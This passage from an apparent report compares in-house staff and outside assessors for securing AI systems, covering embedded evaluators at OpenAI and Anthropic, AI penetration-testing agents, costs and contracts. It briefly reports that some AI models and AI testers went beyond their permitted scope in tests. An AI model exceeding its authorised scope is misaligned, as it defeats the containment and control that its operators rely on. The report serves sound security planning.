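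| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of the company's own tests of model behaviour | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, to an extent OpenAI hasn't specified |
| Accenture | Anthropic | How the company trains, builds and deploys models | Access comparable to an employee's |

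None of OpenAI's four agreements is about the security of its infrastructure. OpenAI described the first assessments as focusing on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. An assessor with access to source code and monitoring systems might notice a security flaw, but none has the job of looking for one. OpenAI's earlier outside testing also focused on its models. The examples it gave for GPT-5 in 2025 included deception and the model's ability to attack other people's computers. At Anthropic, Accenture's wider access could extend to security, depending on what the two companies decide to examine.

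The publishing terms are clearest in Apollo's case. Six of its employees will work at OpenAI for four months and write two reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of the work in public as essential to the agreement. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms are better than anything in the 12 frameworks, although OpenAI still has a large say in the evidence that readers see.

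The other agreements give outsiders less. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the two plan a longer assessment in early 2027. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to audit. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

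Anthropic gives its assessor, Accenture, more access, but it pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work. Neither developer has yet given employee-like access to an assessor that has no commercial ties to it.

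### How much should outsiders see?

Critics of OpenAI's agreements compare them with what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

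In June, before the break-in, the most useful fact an assessor could have learned was that one internal team had seen agents reaching the internet. An assessor who could read internal messages or talk to anyone might have found this out. An assessor who could talk only to people chosen by managers would have been less likely to, because the responsible managers didn't understand its importance and had no reason to choose that team.

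Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed argue that the new terms make it easy for the company to hide things. According to thezvi, the stated reason for their dismissal was improper sharing of information with outside collaborators. The researchers may be angry with OpenAI, but they have seen more of its dealings with assessors than other critics have. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

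Outside evaluators also need time. The nonprofit SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, had agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only a law could change this.

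The developers can make a reasonable case for limits on outside testing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property. Outside testers have had accidents too, including the cases that involved Irregular. OpenAI says AISI reported in August that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the permitted scope in one of its routine tests. Suitable people are also scarce. Robin Bloomfield, who has assessed nuclear safety and advised the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies already.

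The extra risk from letting outsiders in depends on how many people already have access. Suppose a spy has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of succeeding with each person who can read the weights, and that these chances are independent. If 200 employees have access, the spy has about an 18.1% chance of succeeding with at least one. Giving six assessors the same access would raise that to 18.6%. If only 20 employees have access, six assessors would raise the chance from 2.0% to 2.6%, a much larger proportional increase. A developer that has kept access limited therefore has a better reason to refuse outsiders than one that hasn't.

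This argument supports only some of OpenAI's limits. It is a good reason not to let assessors copy weights, but they rarely need copies, because they can study a model's behaviour by running it on the company's machines. It is a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which employees assessors may talk to. Internal messages are a harder case because they can contain passwords and research secrets as well as warnings.

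Testing whether someone could steal the weights may require less trust in outsiders than letting them study the model. The company can put a dummy file of the same size where the weights would be, with the same protections, and ask outside testers to copy it. They would not need to see an unreleased model, its training data or the company's research plans, which developers most want to keep from outsiders. Testers who succeed will know a way through the defences, which is dangerous until the company closes it, so the company should vet them and start the repairs before they leave.

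## Do AI testing tools reduce the need for either?

In-house staff lack time and outside testers are expensive, so software that does part of the job could change the choice between them. An AI tester is a program in which a language model chooses and runs the commands that a human penetration tester would type. A person still does the planning, and the program handles discovery, attack and reporting.

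### How an AI tester works

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe one such program, ARTEMIS, which they built and published. It first runs ordinary scanning tools to map the machines and services on a network. A supervising model keeps a task list and notes, and when a scan finds something promising, it starts a sub-agent, another model instructed to do one job, such as trying common passwords on a particular server. Up to eight sub-agents ran at once in the study.

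Another component tries to reproduce each finding and discards duplicates before anything goes into the report. Models can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so ARTEMIS regularly summarizes its progress, clears the earlier text and continues from the summary. This lets it run for many hours.

Unlike a vulnerability scanner, an AI tester can use a password it found on one machine to get into another, so it can find combinations of flaws that scanners miss.

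### A contest with ten professionals

Lin and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They hired ten security professionals, gave each an account with a student's permissions, and asked for at least ten hours of work. They ran two versions of ARTEMIS, one using only OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other a mixture of models from three companies. They also tried six existing AI agents, three of which found nothing because two refused the job and one stalled while mapping the network.

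| Tester | Flaws reported | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Average of the ten professionals | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, a research agent, with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The researchers devised their own score, which gives more points for flaws that are dangerous and hard to find or exploit. It weights complicated attacks more heavily than a normal client would. Still, the better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Three of the systems in the table used the same model, but their scores ranged from 19 to 53, so the software around a model matters a great deal.

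In the abstract, Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for "certain" versions of ARTEMIS with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 version used only GPT-5, and nearly half its reports were wrong. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $60 figure is based on an average American salary, but an outside firm charges more than its employees earn. Lin and colleagues themselves paid $2,000 for about ten hours.

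False alarms use up much of the saving. At those hourly rates, ten hours of the cheap version cost $182 and produced six valid findings, or about $30 each. Ten hours of the better version cost $590 and produced nine, or about $66 each. If an employee paid $60 an hour needs an hour to check each report, checking the 11 reports from each version adds $660, and the cost per valid finding rises to about $140 for both. The ten professionals submitted only two invalid reports out of 71. The prices also leave out the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them, and a member of the university's IT staff who monitored the network's logs.

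ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. The flaw was in a web page for controlling Windows machines remotely, and ARTEMIS struggled with pages that need a mouse. It reported minor mistakes in the page's settings and moved on. It also reported failed logins as successful, because the server answered a wrong password with a normal-looking response that sent the visitor back to the login page.

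ARTEMIS's preference for typed commands helped in another case. Modern browsers refused to open the control page of an old server, so the professionals gave up on it, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its difficulty was therefore mostly noticing where to look, and the insurer's own staff could point it to the right places. The ten professionals together found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed, and one AI tester with nine valid findings can't replace that variety.

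The study has several limitations. Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually takes one or two weeks. The IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. The sample was too small for statistical tests, and every model in it dates from 2025 or earlier.

### Stronger models on simulated networks

Newer results come mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and has models attack them. One of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish it, in three of ten attempts. By May a newer version of the model had finished it in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability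 advancing?* The network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with much better protection and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

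AISI listed many ways in which Zero Energy is easier than a real target. Its machines had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no login. The models also ran without the safeguards that restrict what the public can ask them to do.

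In other respects, a real network may be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old equipment that builds up in most companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also warns that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

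The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 American and Chinese models attack a more heavily monitored company network, which it describes as "production-grade". The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that only Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained full control. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming results, but it scored the models on what the network's logs proved, not on what the models claimed. The insurer should likewise check an AI tester's reports against the logs.

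Even a perfect simulation of a company network would differ from an assessment in its goal. The models in Zero Energy had to recover one administrator's password data, and a single route was enough. An assessor has to find as many flaws as possible, so success in the simulation doesn't show that the same model would produce a complete list. An audit differs even more, because breaking into the insurer's server doesn't show whether managers reviewed the administrator accounts in March. None of these tests covered the firmware or fast network of a GPU cluster.

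GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into that network, so an owner who tested it with Sol would have received a clean report. The next generation of models got in every time. A clean report from an AI tester can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the system.

### Owners testing their own systems

AISI also tried these tools on its own AI research platform. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, its staff spent two weeks testing a separate copy of the platform that held no real data. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine. A model found a five-step chain that would let this attacker reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. SemiAnalysis's testers found the same kind of failure between customers of GPU clouds.

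Finding the chain cost less than £150 in model use, and the whole project cost less than £1,000, not counting staff wages. If four people worked on it full time at £300 a day each, their wages for the two weeks came to £12,000.

AISI compared three methods. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest to start and produced the most alarming reports. But many of the flaws were less serious than the model suggested, or impossible to exploit, and only the most experienced engineers could tell which ones mattered. This method took more human time than the other two. Letting an agent attack the copy, either on its own or with a security researcher approving each action, took longer to prepare but gave more reliable results. Both approaches found the five-step chain.

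The exercise also tested AISI's alarms. A basic commercial alerting system detected nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of the agents' behaviour. The insurer could use such an exercise to test its own alarms at no extra cost.

A larger trial covered public code from nine British government organisations. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each. One flaw let a stranger run commands in the system that builds a government service by posting a specially written comment on a public page. The organisations already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections against them. The £32 excludes the time staff spent checking, and the case study gives neither those hours nor the number of serious flaws.

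### What gets cheaper, and for whom

At these prices, a small team can afford frequent testing. The insurer's two security employees could run an AI tester on a copy of their serving software every month, and after every major change, for less than an outside firm charges for a day or two. Their own time would be the limit, because if each run produced 11 reports and each report took an hour to check, one employee would spend more than a quarter of a work week on them before repairing anything. Later runs should take less time to check if someone fixes the flaws and records the false alarms.

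Outside testers will probably lose some routine work, such as the yearly test that finds an outdated library and a weak password. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) quotes Paul Chichester, an NCSC director, as saying in June that the latest models were "democratizing pentesting and red teaming" within the British government. There are no good figures yet on whether testing firms have lost business. They will probably keep the work that the tools do badly or that depends on who does it, such as testing unusual hardware, deceiving staff as a real intruder would, and writing a report that a customer will believe.

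Testing firms can use the tools too, and when they do, the client should ask what the firm adds to a run the client could have done itself. If the insurer and its outside firm use the same model, they will tend to miss the same flaws. The insurer would learn more by telling the firm which tool its staff have already used and paying for something different.

Attackers get the same tools, though some get them later than others. In 2025 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards, trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months on AISI's cyber tests. Haigh now puts the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open models to match the Astra models' attacking skills during 2027. An owner can start testing before attackers do, and can give its AI tester source code and network diagrams that outsiders lack. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the owner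 hasn't repaired. Haigh therefore advises organisations to patch within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### What stays with people

Somebody still has to set the scope of the test. An AI tester searches where its owner directs it, so if nobody at the insurer remembers the trial chat interface, the tester may never look there. Somebody also has to get permission before it attacks the cloud company's network. AI testers may go beyond their scope, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes, so the test still needs containment.

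People also have to judge the findings, and AI tools have a mixed record in security teams. The SANS Institute, a security training company, surveyed 536 practitioners in 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that 63% had seen significant shortcomings in AI for detecting and responding to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year, and only 27% called their use of AI mature. The survey was mainly about defence, so it is indirect evidence about AI testing tools. Active use of AI rose from 50% to 78% in the same year, which may explain part of the increase in reported shortcomings.

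Skilled staff get more out of the tools. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that poor instructions and gaps in people's knowledge often held back teams that used AI in hacking contests. Autonomous agents write many of their own instructions, which reduces the first problem, but someone who can't tell a failed login from a successful one won't catch the mistake that ARTEMIS made. The training described earlier is still worth paying for, but it should spend more time on checking evidence and less on running scans.

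Repairs remain slow. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warns that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can confirm them, and that "finding isn't the same as fixing". A model can suggest a patch for the insurer's library, but an employee has to check that the claims application still works afterwards. The insurer also stays responsible for what it tells its customers and can't blame a program for a false statement.

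An AI tester that the owner runs is still self-assessment. The owner decides which reports to dismiss as false alarms and chooses the model, scope, number of attempts and budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further through simulated attacks as the researchers spent more on computing, with no sign of levelling off. An owner can therefore stop early to get a clean report, or may stop early to save money and believe the result.

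An outsider can check such a report fairly cheaply. The insurer's largest client could ask for the tool's settings, its spending and its complete log, then, if the insurer grants access, pay someone independent to repeat the run with a different model. The second run might cost a few hundred dollars, plus the time of someone who can interpret the results.

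## How should an organisation divide the work?

Most organisations can split the checking between employees and outsiders. The insurer can assign some layers to its two security employees and others to a hired firm, and let either group run an AI tester. It has to decide who checks what, how often, and how much to spend.

### The argument for a mixed model

Gomez and colleagues compared three ways to staff an internal audit department at a developer of the most capable models. Employees can do all the work, an employed head of audit can own the plan and bring in specialists (co-sourcing), or an outside firm can do nearly everything. The ratings below are for risk, so lower is better.

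| Arrangement | Doubts about independence | Lack of skill | Leaks of secrets | Cost and rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

Gomez and colleagues prefer the mixed model. The in-house head knows the organisation and can follow up on repairs, while the outsiders bring rare skills and some credibility. The head can also keep the most sensitive material from the outsiders.

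The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, without counting flaws or comparing companies that chose differently. They write that the best arrangement needs more study. Their one case history is Monzo, a British online bank, which outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later co-sourced it, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Monzo's experience shows that a company can change arrangements as it grows, but not which one worked best.

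A crude test of the preference is to count low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, so that lower scores are better. Co-sourcing then scores 5, in-house audit 7 and outsourcing 8. Outsourcing can't beat co-sourcing under any weighting of the headings, because it never has a better rating. In-house audit beats co-sourcing only if secrecy matters more than the other three headings together. The preference is therefore fairly safe if the ratings are right, but two of them are doubtful.

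The specialists' independence is at risk because the employed head chooses them, sets their questions and can decline to hire them again. They face much the same pressure as a SOC 2 auditor. The head can also protect secrets only by showing the specialists less. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, in which METR relied mainly on the company's answers and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence. This protected the secrets, but sceptical readers still have to trust the company's answers.

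The other is the low rating for cost and rigidity, since Gomez and colleagues name coordination as the main drawback of co-sourcing. If both ratings rise to medium, co-sourcing and in-house audit tie at 7 and differ only on skill and secrecy. The insurer lacks skills and has few secrets that a tester needs to see, so co-sourcing suits it. A leading AI developer has plenty of skilled people and a lot to lose from a leak. The case for co-sourcing is therefore weakest at the companies Gomez and colleagues were writing about, although those companies also have the most sceptical public to convince.

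*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) also credits insiders with the best understanding of a complicated system but considers their independence compromised.

Britain's NCSC, quoted in Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, compares a penetration test to a financial audit. A finance team tracks the money every day, and an outside auditor checks that its methods are good enough. In the same way, employees should look for flaws all year, and a penetration test should show whether they do it well. This division works well for accounts, patches and keys, but less well for the scheduler or the fast network, where the staff may have no methods to check and outsiders have to look for flaws themselves.

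### Six questions, in order

An organisation can mostly decide how to divide the work by answering six questions. The first three answers are mostly constraints, and the other three are choices within those constraints.

| Question | What the answer decides | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers does it control? | What it can test, and where it has to ask for evidence or permission | Serving software, accounts, claims application and its own files; part of the scheduler and containers |
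| Who has to be convinced? | Whether an employee's report is enough | Its board, and one large corporate client |
| Which rules bind it? | Where an outsider or an independent employee is compulsory | General security rules, depending on where it operates |
| What can its staff competently test? | Which remaining layers need outside skill | Accounts, patches, keys and network settings, but not yet container escapes |
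| How secret are the assets? | What outsiders may see, and where they work | Claims files are confidential, but dummy files will do for tests |
| How fast does the system change? | How often to test, and so how much in-house time it needs | A new model or major update every month or two |

The insurer should ask its client what evidence the client would accept before buying any. The client might want a penetration test summary, and a SOC 2 report would then cost more without satisfying the client.

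Rules can also exclude teams that mix employees and outsiders. Some EU financial firms must use outside testers for at least every third threat-led test. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a mixed team counts as internal, so a firm can't meet the requirement by adding consultants to its own red team.

Staff competence is the factor organisations are most likely to guess at. The exercise with planted flaws described earlier gives a better estimate, and it is worth running separately for each layer, because an employee who finds 12 of 20 flaws across the whole cluster may have found all those in the accounts and none in the containers.

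If a rule requires an outside auditor, the organisation has to let one in even when the assets are very secret. It can still set conditions to protect them, such as having the auditor work on site with dummy files.

This order is better than starting from what the staff can do, because a manager who starts there is likely to plan only for the layers they already know. It is still reasonable to object that competence should come first, and that an organisation that has never scanned its machines should not pay for anything more advanced. The insurer should certainly run its own scan before the testers arrive, or it will pay them a specialist's rate to find outdated software that a scanner would have listed overnight.

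### What the testing costs

Suppose a specialist in AI infrastructure costs 200,000 a year, including taxes, training and equipment, and an outside tester charges 1,800 a day. Hiring is cheaper if the organisation needs more than about 111 days of testing a year (200,000 / 1,800). Both prices are illustrative, and an organisation should replace them with local ones.

British prices are easy to find because suppliers to the government publish them. The table takes its prices from Razorthorn Security's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025), QinetiQ's *Cyber Penetration Testing Pricing Document* (2024), Pen Test Partners' *PTP Penetration Testing* (2026), and a supplier's rate card titled *G Cloud 14* (2026). The QinetiQ document sets rates for years ahead.

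| Source | Ordinary penetration test, per day | Specialist work, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Razorthorn Security | £900 to £1,150 | |
| QinetiQ, April 2026 to March 2027 | £1,145, or £1,325 for a team leader | Red team £1,273, or £1,591 for a leader |
| Pen Test Partners | £1,200 | Kubernetes £1,300; hardware £1,500 |
| *G Cloud 14* | £1,200 | AI penetration testing £1,600; red team £1,800 |

These are list prices, and a large customer may pay less. Only one of the four suppliers lists AI penetration testing separately, and it charges a third more for that than for an ordinary test. The assumed rate of 1,800 a day is that supplier's price for a red team, so it is high for routine work.

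Employees also cost less than assumed if they are ordinary testers. Remarkable Jobs' *Pen Tester* (2026), an advertisement for a London job, offers £45,000 to £60,000. Adding 40% to the higher salary for taxes, pension, training and tools (another assumption) gives £84,000 a year. Hiring that person breaks even at about 53 days of testing a year against the AI testing rate, and at 70 days against the ordinary rate of £1,200. One advertisement is weak evidence, and somebody who knows GPU clusters would cost much more.

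Freelancers are cheaper. IT Jobs Watch's *Penetration Testing Contract Job Trends* (2026) gives a median of £563 a day, which would move the break-even point for the same employee to about 149 days. But the client then has to vet the tester and arrange the insurance, which a testing firm normally includes in its rate.

The insurer needs perhaps 24 days of monthly testing and ten days of outside testing a year. Buying all 34 days at £1,600 a day would cost £54,400, and a new employee would cost £84,000, so testing alone can't justify a new hire. Existing staff can do the 24 days, about a tenth of one person's working year, and the other ten days cost £16,000.

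The comparison treats a day's work by an employee and by an outsider as equally useful, although they find different flaws. It also counts the employee's whole salary as a cost of testing. If a specialist spent half the year on repairs and other security work that the organisation needed anyway, the break-even point would fall by half.

Some organisations spend nearly as much on outside testing as an employee would cost. In 2023 UKEF, the British government's export credit agency, signed a contract for health checks and penetration tests worth £70,000 a year, which would buy about 54 days at £1,300 a day. UKEF may have wanted independence, or a wider range of skills than one employee has.

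Threat-led testing costs far more. The European Commission expects at least 12 weeks of active testing, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025), which covers red-team tests of financial firms, requires at least three testers. At QinetiQ's rates, three people working full time for 12 weeks would cost about £248,000, excluding the fee for the separate threat intelligence supplier. An insurer with 400 employees would probably not have to commission this testing, because the authorities can exempt insurers whose failure would do little damage to the financial system.

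### How often to test

Suppose an organisation tests every *T* months, and each test finds a given flaw with probability *p*. A flaw that appears at a random moment waits *T*/2 months on average for the next test. It takes 1/*p* tests on average to find it, so there are 1/*p* − 1 further waits of *T* months. The average life of the flaw is

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) months

If the test always works, *p* is 1 and the flaw lasts half the interval, as with the weekly scan for exposed chat interfaces.

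A yearly outside test that finds half of the flaws leaves a flaw open for 1.5 test intervals on average, or 18 months. A monthly in-house test that finds only 20% leaves it open for 4.5 intervals on average, but that is only 4.5 months, a quarter as long, because the test runs twelve times as often.

But some flaws may be of a kind that the staff can never see. Suppose these make up 30% of the total, and the 20% chance applies to the rest. In-house testing alone leaves that 30% open for good. If 20 new flaws appear each year, six of them are invisible to the staff, and after five years 30 such flaws are open. With both kinds of test, the average life is at most

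0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 18 ≈ 8.6 months

This is an upper limit because the outsiders also find some of the flaws that the staff would have found later. Allowing for this overlap gives about 8.0 months.

All these values of *p* are invented. The formula also assumes that flaws appear at random times, that only testing leads to their removal, and that repairs are immediate. If repairs take two months, every average rises by two months.

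The formula also assumes that a test has the same chance of finding a flaw even if earlier tests missed it. This is its least safe assumption. A firm that finds half the flaws may have an even chance of finding each one, or it may always find the same half and never the other. In the second case, the flaws it can find last six months and the rest stay open for good. One year's report would look the same in both cases. One reason to send different testers each year is to guard against the second.

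The same arithmetic can help an organisation decide which tests to spend on. A second outside test each year would cut the average from 8.6 months to about 5.9, while doubling the in-house tests to two a month would cut it to about 7.0. On these figures, the outside test is the better purchase as long as the staff are blind to more than 20% of flaws. Below that, the extra in-house tests cut the average more.

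The insurer can estimate that share after each outside test. Its staff review the flaws they missed and ask whether any check they run could have found them. In the earlier example, the outsiders found 18 flaws, nine of which the staff had missed. If no in-house check could have found five of those nine, the staff's blind spot is about 28% (five of 18). The estimate is rough because it comes from 18 findings and leaves out flaws that the outsiders also missed.

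The timing of tests matters as well as their frequency. When flaws arrive mostly with changes, testing straight after a change removes the first wait of *T*/2. This cuts the average from 18 months to 12 for the yearly test, but only from 4.5 to 4 for the monthly test. So the insurer should book its outside testers for the weeks after the year's biggest change, even if that means moving the date.

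Britain's housing ministry, MHCLG, tells its teams in *How to arrange and manage penetration tests* to aim for a test at least every 12 months, and warns that they may need more after significant changes. The ministry's security team helps them hire an approved outside firm, or can do the test itself if the ministry's technical authority agrees.

### The insurer's year

The two security employees scan every week and test every month, using an AI tester on a copy of the serving software. Each checks the parts the other set up. An internal auditor checks once a year whether the monthly tests took place and covered every machine.

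The outside firm comes for ten days after the largest change. It spends most of that time on the containers, the serving software and the agents, where the staff are weakest, and an employee works alongside it to learn. The summary goes to the corporate client. Every year the insurer asks the cloud company for its audit report and for evidence of isolation between customers.

This plan costs about £16,000 plus a few hundred pounds for model use, and takes roughly 40 days of staff time, including scans and checking results. If the insurer can't afford the whole plan, it should shorten the outside test before it drops the monthly ones. But it shouldn't skip the outside test two years running, because its staff would have no other way to learn about flaws they can't see.

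### The firm that calls a model over the internet

An accountancy firm of 30 people that uses a commercial model to draft letters, for example, controls its data, accounts, keys and applications, but has no right to attack the provider's systems. Most of its security work is simple: keeping a list of who has access, putting a spending limit on every key, and removing permissions that an agent doesn't need. A careful office manager can do this in a few hours a month.

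The firm should also pay for two or three days of testing every year or two by people who have no part in running its IT, at a cost of roughly £2,400 to £3,600. It should schedule a test sooner if it connects the model to a client portal or to outgoing email.

For the rest, the firm reads the provider's audit report. It is too small to negotiate, but it can change providers much more easily than the insurer can move a cluster, so it should switch if the provider won't supply a report.

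### The GPU cloud

A GPU cloud should have its own security specialists because it controls almost every layer and its mistakes expose other companies. If it hands over 100 clusters a year, spends a day checking each one, and tests its shared systems one day a week, it needs about 150 days of testing a year. That exceeds the break-even point even at the high assumed prices.

Those specialists should keep two ordinary customer accounts and try to reach one from the other after every change to the network or the management software. They should also check the network keys and software versions automatically every day. Most of the faults that SemiAnalysis found would have shown up in one of these checks.

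At least once a year, an outside firm should test the cloud's security starting from a customer's account, with instructions to cover the fast network, firmware and management controllers. The cloud provider should give customers a summary that names the firm and the systems it tested. An outside accounting firm or certifier supplies the SOC 2 report or ISO certificate that customers' purchasing departments ask for. A provider that has only the report or certificate has not tested what its customers most need to know.

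The cloud provider should also let customers test isolation between two of their own accounts, and pay outsiders who report leaks. Both are cheap ways to get more people looking for flaws, but staff must be able to handle the reports, so the provider should start paying for them only once the specialists are in place.

### The developer of large models

A developer already has more skilled people than most testing firms, and its main reason to limit outsiders is secrecy. It should therefore rely on a permanent in-house red team and a separate internal audit department whose head reports to the board. The red team looks for ways to steal the weights. The auditors check whether warnings reach people who can act on them. At OpenAI, warnings failed to reach such people before the Hugging Face break-in.

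Outsiders should check the matters on which the public has least reason to take the company's word. One is whether anyone could copy the model weights, which outsiders can test by trying to copy a dummy file. Another is whether the board learned of flaws that the red team found and that remain unfixed. Few firms know firmware, high-speed networks and ordinary intrusion equally well, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract where they lack expertise. Dividing the work this way also lets the developer show each group only the part it is checking, although somebody has to look for flaws in how the parts work together. Governments are better placed than private auditors to imitate foreign intelligence services.

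The developer should run automated tests continuously and bring in outside auditors every year and after any serious incident. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and give limited assurance. They think quarterly audits suit only the riskiest areas or the period after a serious failure, because each audit takes weeks of the security staff's time.

The developer is a customer like the insurer when it rents processors, but it spends enough to demand a contractual right to test.

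### What to put in the contract

The contract should include the written assessment plan and a goal, such as reading a dummy claims file. Testing firms normally price a test by the day, so a client who wants a lower price gets fewer days. The firm should state in writing what it will leave untested if the client cuts the days.

The client has duties too. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) says clients of its approved testing firms should supply network diagrams and any recent vulnerability report, and create the testers' accounts before the start date. If two testers spend a day waiting for a login, it costs the insurer £3,200 at the AI testing rate.

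Approval schemes don't cover every skill. The NCSC warns that it hasn't assessed any firm's ability to analyse specialist technologies such as industrial control systems. The same is probably true of GPU clusters. The insurer should therefore have the contract include the testers' names and CVs, evidence of similar work, and the right to refuse substitutes. For its red-team tests, the ECB asks for a manager with at least five years' experience and for the firm to supply five references.

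To check for conflicts of interest, the ECB asks whether a tester's other services, past or present, could influence its judgement. For the insurer, this rules out the consultants who set up its cluster and any firm that sells it monitoring software. The contract should also bar the testers from bidding for the repairs, since a firm that profits from repairs has a reason to exaggerate the problems it finds.

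The ECB strongly recommends using a different provider for every test. In other fields, *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a survey of audit systems, found that only a minority require auditors to rotate. Rotation is risky for anyone with valuable secrets, because each new firm learns a way into their systems. A small pool of vetted firms is a sensible compromise. Britain's Government Digital Service uses three suppliers on a "taxi rank", according to Stotles' *WP2286 IT Health Check (2025)*. The insurer could alternate between two.

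The insurer should own the report and have the right to show it to clients, regulators and insurers without asking permission. The firm should send it directly to the internal auditor or a board member as well as to the security team, so that nobody can quietly soften it. Firms approved under the NCSC's scheme must also send it their reports on most systems, and a client that might object should know this before signing.

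The contract should set a date for the firm to delete its copies and limit how the firm uses what it learns. The ECB wants providers not to use such knowledge when working for other clients. The insurer should make one exception and let the testers report a previously unknown flaw to the manufacturer if other companies use the product.

The price of an outside test should include a retest, because otherwise the client may decide it can't afford one. A two-day retest within 60 days of the report would cost the insurer about £3,200. The contract should also require the testers to remove every account, file and program they left behind, and the insurer's staff should check that they did. A forgotten test account with administrator rights is a new security flaw, and at the insurer it might stay open until the next monthly test or much longer.
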